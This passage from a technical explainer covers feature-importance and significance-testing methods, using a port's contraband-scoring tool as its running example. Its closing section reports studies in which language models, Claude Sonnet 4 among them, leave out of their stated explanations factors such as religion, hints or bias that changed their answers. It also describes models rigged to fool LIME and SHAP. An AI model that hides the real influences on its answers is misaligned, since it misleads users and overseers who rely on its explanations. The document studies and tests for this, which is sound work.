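Adding copies can also change a ranking. If the port stored the weight a third time, in kilograms, each copy's conditional value would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Another feature with a value of 0.4 would then rank first, though neither the predictions nor the cargo had changed. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats this sensitivity to redundant features as a failure of consistency and proves that Shapley values are subject to it in general. One remedy is to group closely related columns and report one value per group.

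Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but strongly correlated features cause similar problems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that a ranking of such features cannot be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties all at once. The tonnes and pounds models, for example, are equally accurate but rank the columns in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of them or declare a tie. The preprint also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

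One recommendation is to average importance over at least 25 retrained models. This gives a more stable ranking of the features such models tend to use, but the port runs only one of them. A lender that must tell an applicant which factors it scored can't rely on an average that includes models it never used.

### Importance and causation

None of these measures shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish what causes a tool's output from what causes the real-world outcome, two questions that are easy to confuse. Independent Shapley values describe how the values entered into a tool affect its output. Examining how the tool works can't establish whether the corresponding facts about a shipper cause smuggling.

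Suppose being a first-time shipper raises the tool's scores, and the port responds by making every new shipper send one empty container before any cargo. The scores fall because no cargo now comes from a first-time shipper, but smugglers can follow the rule and keep smuggling, so the amount of contraband may not change. Similarly, in the pneumonia data described earlier, asthma helped predict who would die, but giving patients asthma would not have protected them.

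Refitting comes closest to measuring information in the data, but even then, as Burk and colleagues state, feature importance does not imply a causal effect on the outcome. A feature can help predict the outcome because it causes the outcome, because the outcome causes it, or because something else causes both.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version of Shapley values that includes a feature's indirect effects through other features. To use it, someone must first specify how the features affect one another, and the formula provides no way to check this. To find out whether a new rule reduces smuggling, the port would get better evidence from a trial that applies the rule to randomly chosen shippers than from any ranking of features.

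### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the best-known study of disagreement between explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

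The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, a form of SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets. One dataset, from the criminal risk tool COMPAS, had seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they ranked regions of a picture. The correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, when they ranked single pixels.

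In a separate online study, about 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. According to Krishna and colleagues, in 86% of the responses participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Defenders of importance scores can reply that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The COMPAS results support this. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed strongly with each other. So did integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input value, which both measure contributions. The two groups disagreed strongly with each other, as one would expect. For example, a container of exactly average weight can have a steep slope for weight, because a heavier one would score much higher, but its weight contributes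 nothing to the difference between its score and an average score.

Sarpong and Commey develop this argument in their 2026 survey. They trace disagreement to five choices that users rarely see:

- how a method represents a missing feature
- which reference case it compares with
- what path it follows between the reference and the actual case
- which altered cases it treats as nearby
- what rule it uses to pass credit back through a network.

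They consider dependence on the reference a fault only if a researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the only correct one. That is reasonable for a researcher who knows what the choices mean. But the people in the 2022 study worked with or studied these methods and still had no good way to choose, so a list of settings would probably not help an officer much. The port would do better to write its question into the contract and have a specialist choose settings to match. For a Shapley value, the contract should at least specify which version to use and which consignments to average over.

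*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more. That could make a model easier to explain, but agreement would not prove the explanations right, since the methods could share a flaw.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Some methods have a more serious problem than disagreement. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A heat map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal during this process.

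Randomisation changed the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. Those two methods' maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any training. With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird in the picture after randomisation, but the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones.

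The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit had no connection with its label.

Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the tested methods that left the gradients unmodified did respond to randomised weights. Sarpong and Commey regard the tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular job.

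The port can easily run the label test on its own tool by shuffling the contraband labels among past consignments, retraining the model, and calculating the ranking again. If the new ranking closely resembles the old one, the old one probably doesn't reflect anything the tool learned about contraband.

### Models that hide a feature

LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on artificial cases. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can exploit this by building a model that detects whether a case looks artificial. The model uses a sensitive feature, such as race, for real cases and a harmless one for artificial cases. The explanation then names the harmless feature instead of the sensitive one.

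*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a method intended to resist this attack. More simply, the port can look for pairs of real consignments that are nearly identical except for the sensitive feature and compare their scores. A hidden rule has to operate on real cargo, so it should show up in these comparisons if there are enough pairs.

A supplier may not need a trick to hide a model's real reasons, because accepted methods give different answers for the same prediction and the supplier can choose among them. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes a talk on this by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. A lender may prefer not to say why it refused a loan, since applicants could use the reason to make small changes that get them approved. It can instead pick a method that produces a harmless-looking explanation. Von Luxburg therefore doubted that a legal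 right to an explanation achieves much when the two sides' interests conflict. Fixing the method and its settings before the supplier calculates anything would remove some of this freedom, though the supplier would still control the model.

### What a positive score does not show

Suppose the tool scores containers using only their weight. If the average score across all containers is 0.03 and a 12-tonne container scores 0.10, weight's Shapley value for that container is +0.07. The value is the same whether the score is rising or falling with weight at 12 tonnes, so a shipper who learns that weight raised the score can't tell whether a lighter container would score lower.

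Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its feature contributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and the average output. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's effect.

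Now suppose someone uses only the contributions to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Specificity is how reliably the person keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is how reliably they reject it when the second is true. In the worst case over all the models that the training method could have produced,

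specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than a coin toss. The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur together with any contribution. Because a complete method compares the case with distant ones, changing the model's behaviour far away can change the contribution while leaving its behaviour near the case untouched.

The theorem assumes that the model could take a wide variety of shapes, as neural networks can, and that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods correctly identify the slope. The theorem rules out using a method with both completeness and linearity to infer local behaviour reliably without further assumptions. Later papers sometimes misstate this. Caraker and colleagues, for example, write that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

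A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time and recorded the outputs. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

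The networks were small by today's standards, but the theorem still applies to newer models, which can represent at least as wide a range of functions. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly. For the 12-tonne container, the port could rescore the same record at every half-tonne from 8 to 16 and see where the score rises or falls. Testing many features together takes many more queries. In the researchers' example, about 20,000 queries were enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which changing ten features by 5% moved the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes too steeply.

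### Finding leaks and data errors

Importance scores have a better record at exposing features that a model should not be using. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes an image classifier trained on a public collection of photographs. When it identified horses, heat maps often highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the animal. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a photograph of a car made it report a horse.

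Researchers can also test this ability deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe a method by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a telltale word in the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top. Unlike most tests of explanations, this one has a known right answer. The port could do the same by adding an invented column that matches the contraband label in 95% of past cases, retraining the tool, and seeing where each measure ranks the column.

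The choice of measure also affects whether a leak is found. Suppose the port's data include both the inspection bay number, which is the leak described earlier, and the number of the team that works in each bay. Refitting without either column would not make the predictions worse, because the other contains the same information. Both columns would score zero, and the leak would go unnoticed. Permutation importance would show that the tool relies on at least one of them, and shuffling the two together would show how much it relies on them as a pair.

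A leak and a very good predictor both appear at the top of a ranking, so the ranking alone can't show which is which. Someone who knows how the port works has to check whether staff fill in each of the highest-ranked columns before the tool scores a consignment.

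## Putting p-values and error ranges on feature importance

Suppose a supplier's ranking for the port puts route first, with a permutation importance of 0.0026, and declared value second, with 0.0021. Each figure is the average rise in squared error across 10,000 consignments when the supplier shuffled that column. If the rise for route has a standard deviation of 0.08 across consignments, its average has a standard error of 0.08 / √10,000 = 0.0008 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0010 to 0.0042. Another 10,000 consignments could easily put declared value first, but a reader can't tell that from the ranking alone.

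### Where the variation comes from

An importance score could have come out differently for four reasons:

- Random steps in the calculation, such as a different set of shuffles.
- The test sample. Other consignments would have given other errors.
- Retraining. The same training method produces a somewhat different model from other past cases, or from another random starting point.
- The choice of model. Another model might predict equally well but use the features differently.

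Most intervals cover only some of these sources of variation. A supplier could repeat the shuffling 1,000 times on the same consignments and truthfully print "0.0026 ± 0.00005", because averaging over many shuffles removes nearly all the variation from the random shuffling. The uncertainty from the test sample would still be about ± 0.0016.

| How someone made the range | Random steps | Test sample | Retraining | Choice of model |
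|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles on the same cases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spread across test cases, one fixed model | Only with enough repeats | Yes | No | No |
| Refits on resampled data, with a correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest and lowest score among equally accurate models | No | No | No | Yes |

An interval for one fixed model is enough for an auditor who wants to know about that model. It doesn't account for how importance might change with retraining or a different choice of model, so it can't support a claim about smuggling in general or about next year's version of the tool.

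To include retraining, the port can refit the tool many times on random subsets of its data and recalculate the importance each time. The subsets overlap, so the refits agree more closely than independent ones would, and an ordinary standard error is too small. The software that Burk and colleagues describe includes a correction by Nadeau and Bengio:

standard error = s × √(1/J + n_test / n_train)

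Here s is the standard deviation of the scores across J refits, and the two n's are the numbers of test and training cases in each refit. With 25 refits that each train on 90% of the data, which Burk and colleagues cite as a recommended setting, the standard error is 0.39s, about twice the 0.20s that the ordinary formula gives. The software omits the intervals that others have proposed for SAGE, the Shapley measure of a model's overall reliance on each feature, because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.

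### Two null hypotheses that people confuse

A p-value beside a feature could refer to either of two null hypotheses:

1. This model does not use the feature.
2. The feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known.

A model can use a column that adds no information beyond the other columns. In the previous section's example, one model used the declared weight in tonnes and ignored a column giving the same weight in pounds. The tonnes column added nothing to the pounds column.

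A model can also fail to use a feature that carries information about the outcome. Suppose contraband is more common in containers with very low or very high declared weights, but the supplier's model can only relate weight to contraband with a straight line. The best line may be flat, so the model doesn't use weight. A large p-value for the hypothesis that the model doesn't use weight would then be a bad reason to stop recording weights.

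### The conditional randomisation test

The conditional randomisation test, which the first section introduced briefly, addresses the second hypothesis. To find out whether being a first-time shipper adds anything to the other features, the port would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a score for how well the feature helps to predict contraband, such as a model's accuracy on consignments it did not learn from.
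2. For every consignment, estimate from its other features how likely each value of the feature is.
3. Draw a replacement column using those probabilities, and leave the outcomes and all other columns alone.
4. Calculate the score for this altered copy of the data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for example until there are 999 copies.

The formula from the first section then gives the p-value: p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as high) / (total number of copies + 1). If 12 of 999 copies score at least as high, p is 0.013.

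As with conformal prediction, the guarantee comes from ranking. If the null hypothesis is true, the real column is one more draw from the same probabilities, so its score ranks in the top 50 of the 1,000 at most 5% of the time.

As a simple example, suppose route is the only other feature and the score is the number of contraband finds among first-time shippers. In the port's records, first-time shippers send 43% of consignments on the northern route and 8% on the southern route. Replacement columns drawn with those probabilities assign an average of about 58 of the 200 finds to first-time shippers. The real number is 60, and about 420 of 999 replacement columns would reach it, so p is about 0.42. Ordinary shuffling, which ignores the route, almost never reaches 60. First-time shippers do carry more contraband, but the test gives little evidence that their status tells an officer anything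 more once the route is known.

The number of copies limits how small a p-value can be. With 99 copies, the smallest possible value is 0.01. If the port tests 20 features with the Bonferroni correction, each feature needs a p-value below 0.0025, which is impossible with 99 copies.

The test assumes that the probabilities in step 2 are right. The model that predicts contraband doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor one makes real effects harder to detect.

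Salem used one copy of TabPFN to predict the outcome and another to predict each feature from the others. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Its developers trained it on many artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. The score was the average log-probability that the outcome-predicting copy gave to the true outcomes in a held-out fifth of the data.

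Salem ran the test five times on each of 11 simulated datasets, with 1,000 replacement columns per feature. On eight datasets it found every relevant feature in every run. On two others it found 60% and 40%. The last had only two features, which were almost identical, and the test never detected the one that mattered.

At a 5% threshold, the share of irrelevant features that came out significant ranged from 0% to 10%. Salem suggests that errors in modelling the features caused the higher rates. That is plausible, but the 10% comes from two rejections in 20 tests, which can easily happen by chance. The paper's discussion is also inconsistent about which datasets had raised error rates, so the results are best read as showing that the method can work. The method also requires a lot of computation. With 20 features and 999 copies of each, the port would have to score its test data about 20,000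 times.

### Why no test can avoid assumptions

When the other features are continuous, no useful test of whether a feature adds information given the others is valid for every possible data distribution, even if a supplier claims that its test is. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test's false-positive rate is at most 5% for every distribution in which the feature adds no information, then the test detects a real effect at most 5% of the time, whatever that effect is, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time.

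To see why, suppose the port records weights to many decimal places. The last few digits could encode whether the shipper is new. First-time status would then add no information beyond the weight, but no realistic number of consignments would reveal the code. The data would look like data in which first-time status does add information. A test that must be right in the first case therefore can't reject the hypothesis of no added information in the second.

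The result does not apply if the other features take only a few values. For example, the port can compare new and regular shippers separately on each of its two routes and combine the results. This becomes impractical with 20 features, because hardly any two consignments match on all of them. Testing whether two variables are related, without accounting for other features, also needs no such assumptions, because simple shuffling works.

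Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable if someone knows how the feature depends on the others, which is what the conditional randomisation test assumes. They propose a different assumption for cases where nobody does. The generalised covariance measure predicts both the feature x and the outcome y from the other features, then multiplies what is left over:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − predicted xᵢ) × (yᵢ − predicted yᵢ)

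T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the feature adds nothing, T roughly follows a normal curve, which gives the p-value. For this to work, the two predictors must approach the true expected values fast enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 consignments, that product should be well below 0.0001. The measure can also miss real effects that cancel out. If new shippers are riskier on one route and safer by the same amount on the other, the average of R may be zero.

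The theorem means that a port needs some knowledge of its own data to choose a test, but testing can still be useful. If a supplier can't name the assumption behind a p-value, they probably haven't checked it.

### Testing one fixed model with AICO

Testing what a particular model gains from a feature is an easier problem. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, do this by hiding one feature at a time. For a number such as weight, they replace the real value with the average in the training data. For a category, they use the most common other value. For each held-out case, they then compare the model's error with and without the mask:

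Δᵢ = L(f(masked xᵢ), yᵢ) − L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A positive Δ means that hiding the feature made this prediction worse. The null hypothesis is that the median Δ is zero or less, meaning that no more than half of predictions get worse. Testing this is like testing whether a coin favors heads. If 530 of 1,000 predictions get worse, p is about 0.03, because a fair coin gives 530 or more heads in 1,000 flips about 3% of the time. The full method adds a small random element when the count falls exactly on the threshold, so that the false-positive rate is exactly 5% when the median is zero.

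A confidence interval for the median is just as simple to compute. With 100 test cases, the port would sort the values of Δ and take the 40th and 61st as the ends of a 96% interval. None of this requires retraining or assumptions about the shape of the data, but the test cases must be independent, and several consignments from one shipper would not be.

The median describes the typical case, so it can miss effects that occur only in rare cases. Suppose weight affects the tool's score only above 28 tonnes, and 2% of containers are that heavy. Replacing weight with an average of 12 tonnes leaves the other 98% of scores unchanged, so the median is zero and AICO does not detect the effect of weight. Permutation importance could still be positive, because it averages over all containers, including the heavy ones with large errors.

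AICO also can't establish that a model ignores a feature. A model may rely on a meaningless feature that makes its predictions worse, in which case the median would be zero or negative. A lender that must tell an applicant which factors it actually scored can't leave one out just because its p-value was large.

Giesecke and colleagues applied the method to a model of credit-card default, using records of 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders from 2005. Repayment status in each of the past six months, marital status, sex and age were all significant at the 1% level. The median effects of the three personal characteristics were at least ten times smaller than those of repayment status, a difference that an auditor who saw only the p-values would miss. The amounts billed and paid each month were not significant. Bills are probably similar from month to month, so hiding one month may have little effect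 while the others remain. AICO can also test features as a group, which would be better here.

### Leaving the feature out

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the refitting measure from the previous section, can also have an interval. The port would train both models on part of its data and compare their errors on the remaining cases. The average difference, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a 95% interval. This interval describes those two trained models and does not include the variation from retraining.

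Splitting the data has a cost, because cases held back for the test can't help to train the model. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, avoid the split by training thousands of small models. Each one learns from a "minipatch", a random subset of the cases and features, and the final prediction is their average. To test route on consignment 4,417, the method compares two averages:

- the prediction from all the small models that did not learn from this consignment
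- the prediction from those that saw neither this consignment nor the route column.

Repeating this for every consignment gives a set of differences and an interval, without any further training. An earlier version chose features at random. Cheng and Zheng's version runs several rounds and more often chooses features that looked important in the previous one, which improved its predictions in simulations. But a feature that looks unimportant at first appears in fewer minipatches, so its score tends to stay low.

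They tested the method on brain-tissue data from 507 people to find which of 86 candidate genes were related to cognition. Across ten random splits of the data, it selected the same two genes every time and a third once. With ordinary LOCO or any of four other methods, no gene was significant in five or more splits. This consistency is encouraging, but the training sets overlapped heavily, and nobody knows for certain which genes matter.

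The guarantee holds only in large samples, requires the small models to be fairly stable, and covers numerical outcomes with squared error. The port could use it when predicting a container's weight, but the theory doesn't yet extend to yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a container holds contraband. The result also describes the minipatch ensemble, so the port can't use it to explain a supplier's existing model.

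### Importance for the best possible model

LOCO can understate a feature's value if the training method is poor. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance without reference to any particular model:

ψ = V(f₀) − V(f₀ without the feature)

Here f₀ is the rule that predicts best across the whole population, and V measures how well a rule predicts. The other term is V for the best rule that does not use the feature. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition, which also works for groups of features.

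A feature's importance depends on the choice of V. If at most half the consignments in any identifiable group at the port contain contraband, the most accurate yes-or-no rule classifies every consignment as clean, with or without any given feature. Every feature then has zero importance when V is accuracy. Using AUC instead would show which features help to rank consignments.

Nobody knows the best rule, f₀, so it has to be estimated by training strong models with and without the feature. The estimates will be slightly wrong, but V is nearly flat around f₀ because f₀ is the best rule, just as the ground is nearly level at the top of a hill. An error of size e in the rule reduces V by only about e². If e shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), this reduction shrinks faster than the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n, and the usual interval becomes valid in large samples. With 10,000 cases,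 n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, the same as 1/√n.

The usual interval for a feature's importance, ψ, can fail when the true importance is zero, because ψ can't be negative. Williamson and colleagues found this case hard to handle in earlier work, and the 2020 framework adds a separate valid test for it. A port that wants to drop a feature needs that test.

### Error rates and computing costs

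Giesecke and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with 12 relevant and seven irrelevant features. The conditional permutation test and the holdout randomisation test are variants of the conditional randomisation test. With 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases, every method found all 12 relevant features in all 1,000 runs. The last column shows how often each method flagged an irrelevant feature at the 5% level, as a range from the least often flagged feature to the most often flagged.

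| Method | Main requirement | Extra training for 19 features | Irrelevant features flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation test | Realistic replacement values | 19 models of the features | 4.2–7.7% |
| Holdout randomisation test | Realistic replacement values | 19 models of the features | 4.1–6.0% |
| AICO | Independent test cases, a suitable mask | None | 0.3–4.9% |
| LOCO | Independent test cases | 19 retrained models | 9.0–12.5% |

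The first two methods should flag irrelevant features 5% of the time. With 1,000 runs, chance could easily raise that to about 6%, but not to 7.7%, so the conditional permutation test really did flag them slightly too often.

The figures for AICO and LOCO must be interpreted differently, because neither method tests whether a feature carries information in the population. Two networks trained separately will differ slightly, and LOCO may correctly detect that one predicts better. That does not show that the missing feature caused the difference, so LOCO is a poor choice for deciding which features matter when training is noisy.

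AICO's false-positive rates were below 1% for five of the irrelevant features and close to 5% for the two that were strongly correlated with each other. Replacing either of these two with its average creates combinations of values the network has rarely seen. In a larger experiment, each of the two was significant in about 6% of 2,000 runs. Averaging three networks and masking each feature with a value predicted from the others reduced this to one significant result for the pair across the 2,000 runs.

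In a larger version of the comparison, AICO was also more than 1,000 times faster than the holdout randomisation test, the next fastest of the four methods. These results come from AICO's developers, one of whom works for a lending company that might use the method commercially, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

### The range across equally accurate models

None of these intervals shows what would happen if the port chose another model that predicts just as well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed measuring this directly. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

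reliance = error after scrambling the feature / original error,

so a value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference. They then take every model of a chosen type whose error is within a small margin of the best, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them. They call this range model class reliance.

Their illustration uses 300 simulated cases with two features. Many classifiers, each with a different curved boundary, separate the two classes about equally well. One of them depends least on the first feature, another depends on it most, and the rest fall in between.

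To see how wide the range can be, suppose the port predicts a container's actual weight from its declared weight and its freight charge, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. These two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The best model adds half of each and has a mean squared error of 0.25. The port will accept any model whose error is at most 5% higher.

| Coefficients (declared weight, freight charge) | Error | Error after scrambling declared weight | Reliance on declared weight |
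|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.2625 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.2625 | 1.35 | 5.1 |

All three models are acceptable, but their reliance on declared weight varies from 1.5 to 5.1, and the full range is slightly wider. With enough data, a confidence interval for the middle model could be as narrow as 2.9 to 3.1, and it would not show this variation between models.

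If the lowest reliance in the range is well above 1, every good model of that type relies on the feature. If it is 1, the port could choose an equally good model that doesn't use the feature, which matters when the feature is something like nationality. The highest reliance is an upper limit on how much a supplier's secret model could rely on the feature, provided the model is of the same type and just as accurate. The range depends on the margin and the type of model, so a report should state both. Finding the two ends is practical for linear models but much harder for large neural networks.

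### What to ask of a tool that prints a p-value for each feature

The port should put these questions to the supplier before using the numbers:

1. **What is the null hypothesis?** The answer should be a sentence about this model, about the training method or about the population. A lender explaining its model needs the first, while a port deciding which data to collect needs the last.
2. Did the developers use the test cases for training or for choosing the model? If so, the p-values may be too small.
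3. What did the method put in place of the real values? A test that draws replacements should come with evidence that they look like real cargo, and AICO should come with its reference values.
4. Which of the four sources of variation does the interval include?
5. How large is the effect, in the units of the error measure?
6. How many features did the tool test, and how did it correct for that? P-values for related features are not independent. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the share of false findings for exploration and the chance of any false finding for confirmation. For the first, they note that the Benjamini–Yekutieli method remains valid under any form of dependence.

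The port can also test the p-values itself by adding columns of random numbers that have nothing to do with contraband and retraining the tool with one such column at a time. Some columns should be correlated with real features, since those are harder for a test to handle. If the p-values are sound, about 10 columns in 200 should get a p-value below 0.05. If the runs are also independent, 18 or more would do so only about 1% of the time. With AICO or LOCO, a high count may mean that the trained models actually gain a little accuracy from noise by chance. Even then, the port couldn't use those p-values to decide which features carry information about smuggling.

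## Asking a language model which factors drove its answer

The importance scores in the last two sections come from calculations on a model's outputs. When an officer asks a chat tool which factors drove its answer, the tool instead writes a list. It can also write weights, such as "route 0.4, cargo 0.3, shipper's history 0.3", that look like the output of a Shapley calculation. Nothing in this process compares the list or the weights with what influenced the answer.

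A list like this can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who note that an explanation can have either property without the other. McMahon wants intelligence tools to meet the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standards for explainable AI, one of which is that explanations correctly reflect the system's process. Someone has to test whether a tool meets that standard, because a reader can judge only plausibility.

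### Changing one factor and rerunning

Suppose the port's chat tool reads informants' statements and decides whether each one justifies a search. Its explanations mention how detailed the statement is and whether it matches the shipping records. An officer suspects that the informant's nationality also matters, and tests this as follows:

1. Take 100 past statements and write two versions of each, which differ only in the informant's nationality. The name and other details must fit both versions.
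2. Run each version in a new session, with the same model and prompt, and save the answers and explanations.
3. Run one version of each statement again without changing it, to see how often the answer changes by itself.
4. Count the pairs in which the two versions got different answers, and note which version got the search.
5. Check whether the explanations in those pairs give nationality as a reason. Repeating it in a summary of the statement doesn't count.

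Suppose the answers differ in 30 of the 100 pairs, and none of the 60 explanations in those pairs mentions nationality. The 30 alone would prove little. A tool that answered "search" at random 80% of the time would disagree with itself in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, even if nobody had changed anything. But suppose the unchanged reruns differ in only 5 of 100 cases, and that in 27 of the 30 pairs the informant from country A got the search and the one from country B did not. If nationality had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 3 would then occur less than once in 100,000 such tests. (This calculation is McNemar's test.)

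Nationality therefore produces a net difference of 24 searches per 100 statements, and the explanations don't mention it. The officer can't say that nationality decided any particular case, since a few of the 30 answers probably changed by chance. With only 30 pairs, the true rate at which explanations mention nationality could be as high as about 10%. The test also doesn't show that the tool is wrong to use nationality, which might be relevant to what an informant could have known.

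An explanation can also name a factor that made no difference. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, sort the results of such tests into four groups:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the answer | Correct | Omission |
| Factor didn't change the answer | False claim | Correct |

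They summarise the table as a correlation between influence and mention. Suppose the port tests 100 changes to the tool's input, of which 30 alter its answer. If the explanations mention 20 of those 30 and 10 of the other 70, the correlation is

(20 × 60 − 10 × 10) / √(30 × 70 × 30 × 70) = 0.52.

A tool that listed every possible factor would never omit one, but it would get no credit on this measure because it would mention factors regardless of their influence on its answer.

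The "false claim" group is the least certain, because a factor might reduce the tool's probability of answering "search" from 95% to 80% without changing its usual answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses an older test, in which researchers insert a random adjective into the input and check whether the new explanation mentions it. The paper does not count an unchanged answer as evidence for or against the explanation's faithfulness. Measuring changes in the answer's probability, from token probabilities or many reruns, would reveal some of these smaller effects.

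A user can also ask the tool which change to the input would reverse its answer, then make that change and rerun the tool. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) judges a model's suggested changes partly by whether they change its answer and how small they are. If the answer reverses, the user knows that the named factor can affect it, but not that the tool named every factor that does.

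### What models leave out

In the first demonstrations, researchers planted an influence in the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's step-by-step reasoning can leave out an influence that steered its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in reasoning models, which could use a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

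*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) estimates how much each concept already in a question, such as a patient's age, affects a model's answer, and compares this with the effect implied by the model's explanation. It puts both effects on a common scale and measures how closely they match. On a social bias task, some explanations hid the influence of bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model.

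*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its explanations. One language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and suggested factors that might affect a decision. Software then generated paired versions of up to 2,500 applications for each factor and ran them through seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The software reported a factor if McNemar's test was significant after a Bonferroni correction and the model cited the factor in at most 30% of the responses where its decision changed.

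In one example, the software added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one applicant, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. Every gender effect that passed the test favoured women, and every race effect favoured minority applicants.

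To check their method, the researchers gave a model 40 secret biases and 40 that it was told to state openly. The method detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 of the open ones. But the method can find only factors that a language model suggests, and the paired versions may differ in more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for reasons like this.

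Models also differ in how much they disclose. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A model can mention a factor and still be influenced by it, so Grok's higher rate doesn't mean it is less biased. Training in reasoning doesn't necessarily increase disclosure. On loan applications, the reasoning model QwQ-32B disclosed factors at almost the same rate as a related model without that training.

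### Named factors and tables of weights

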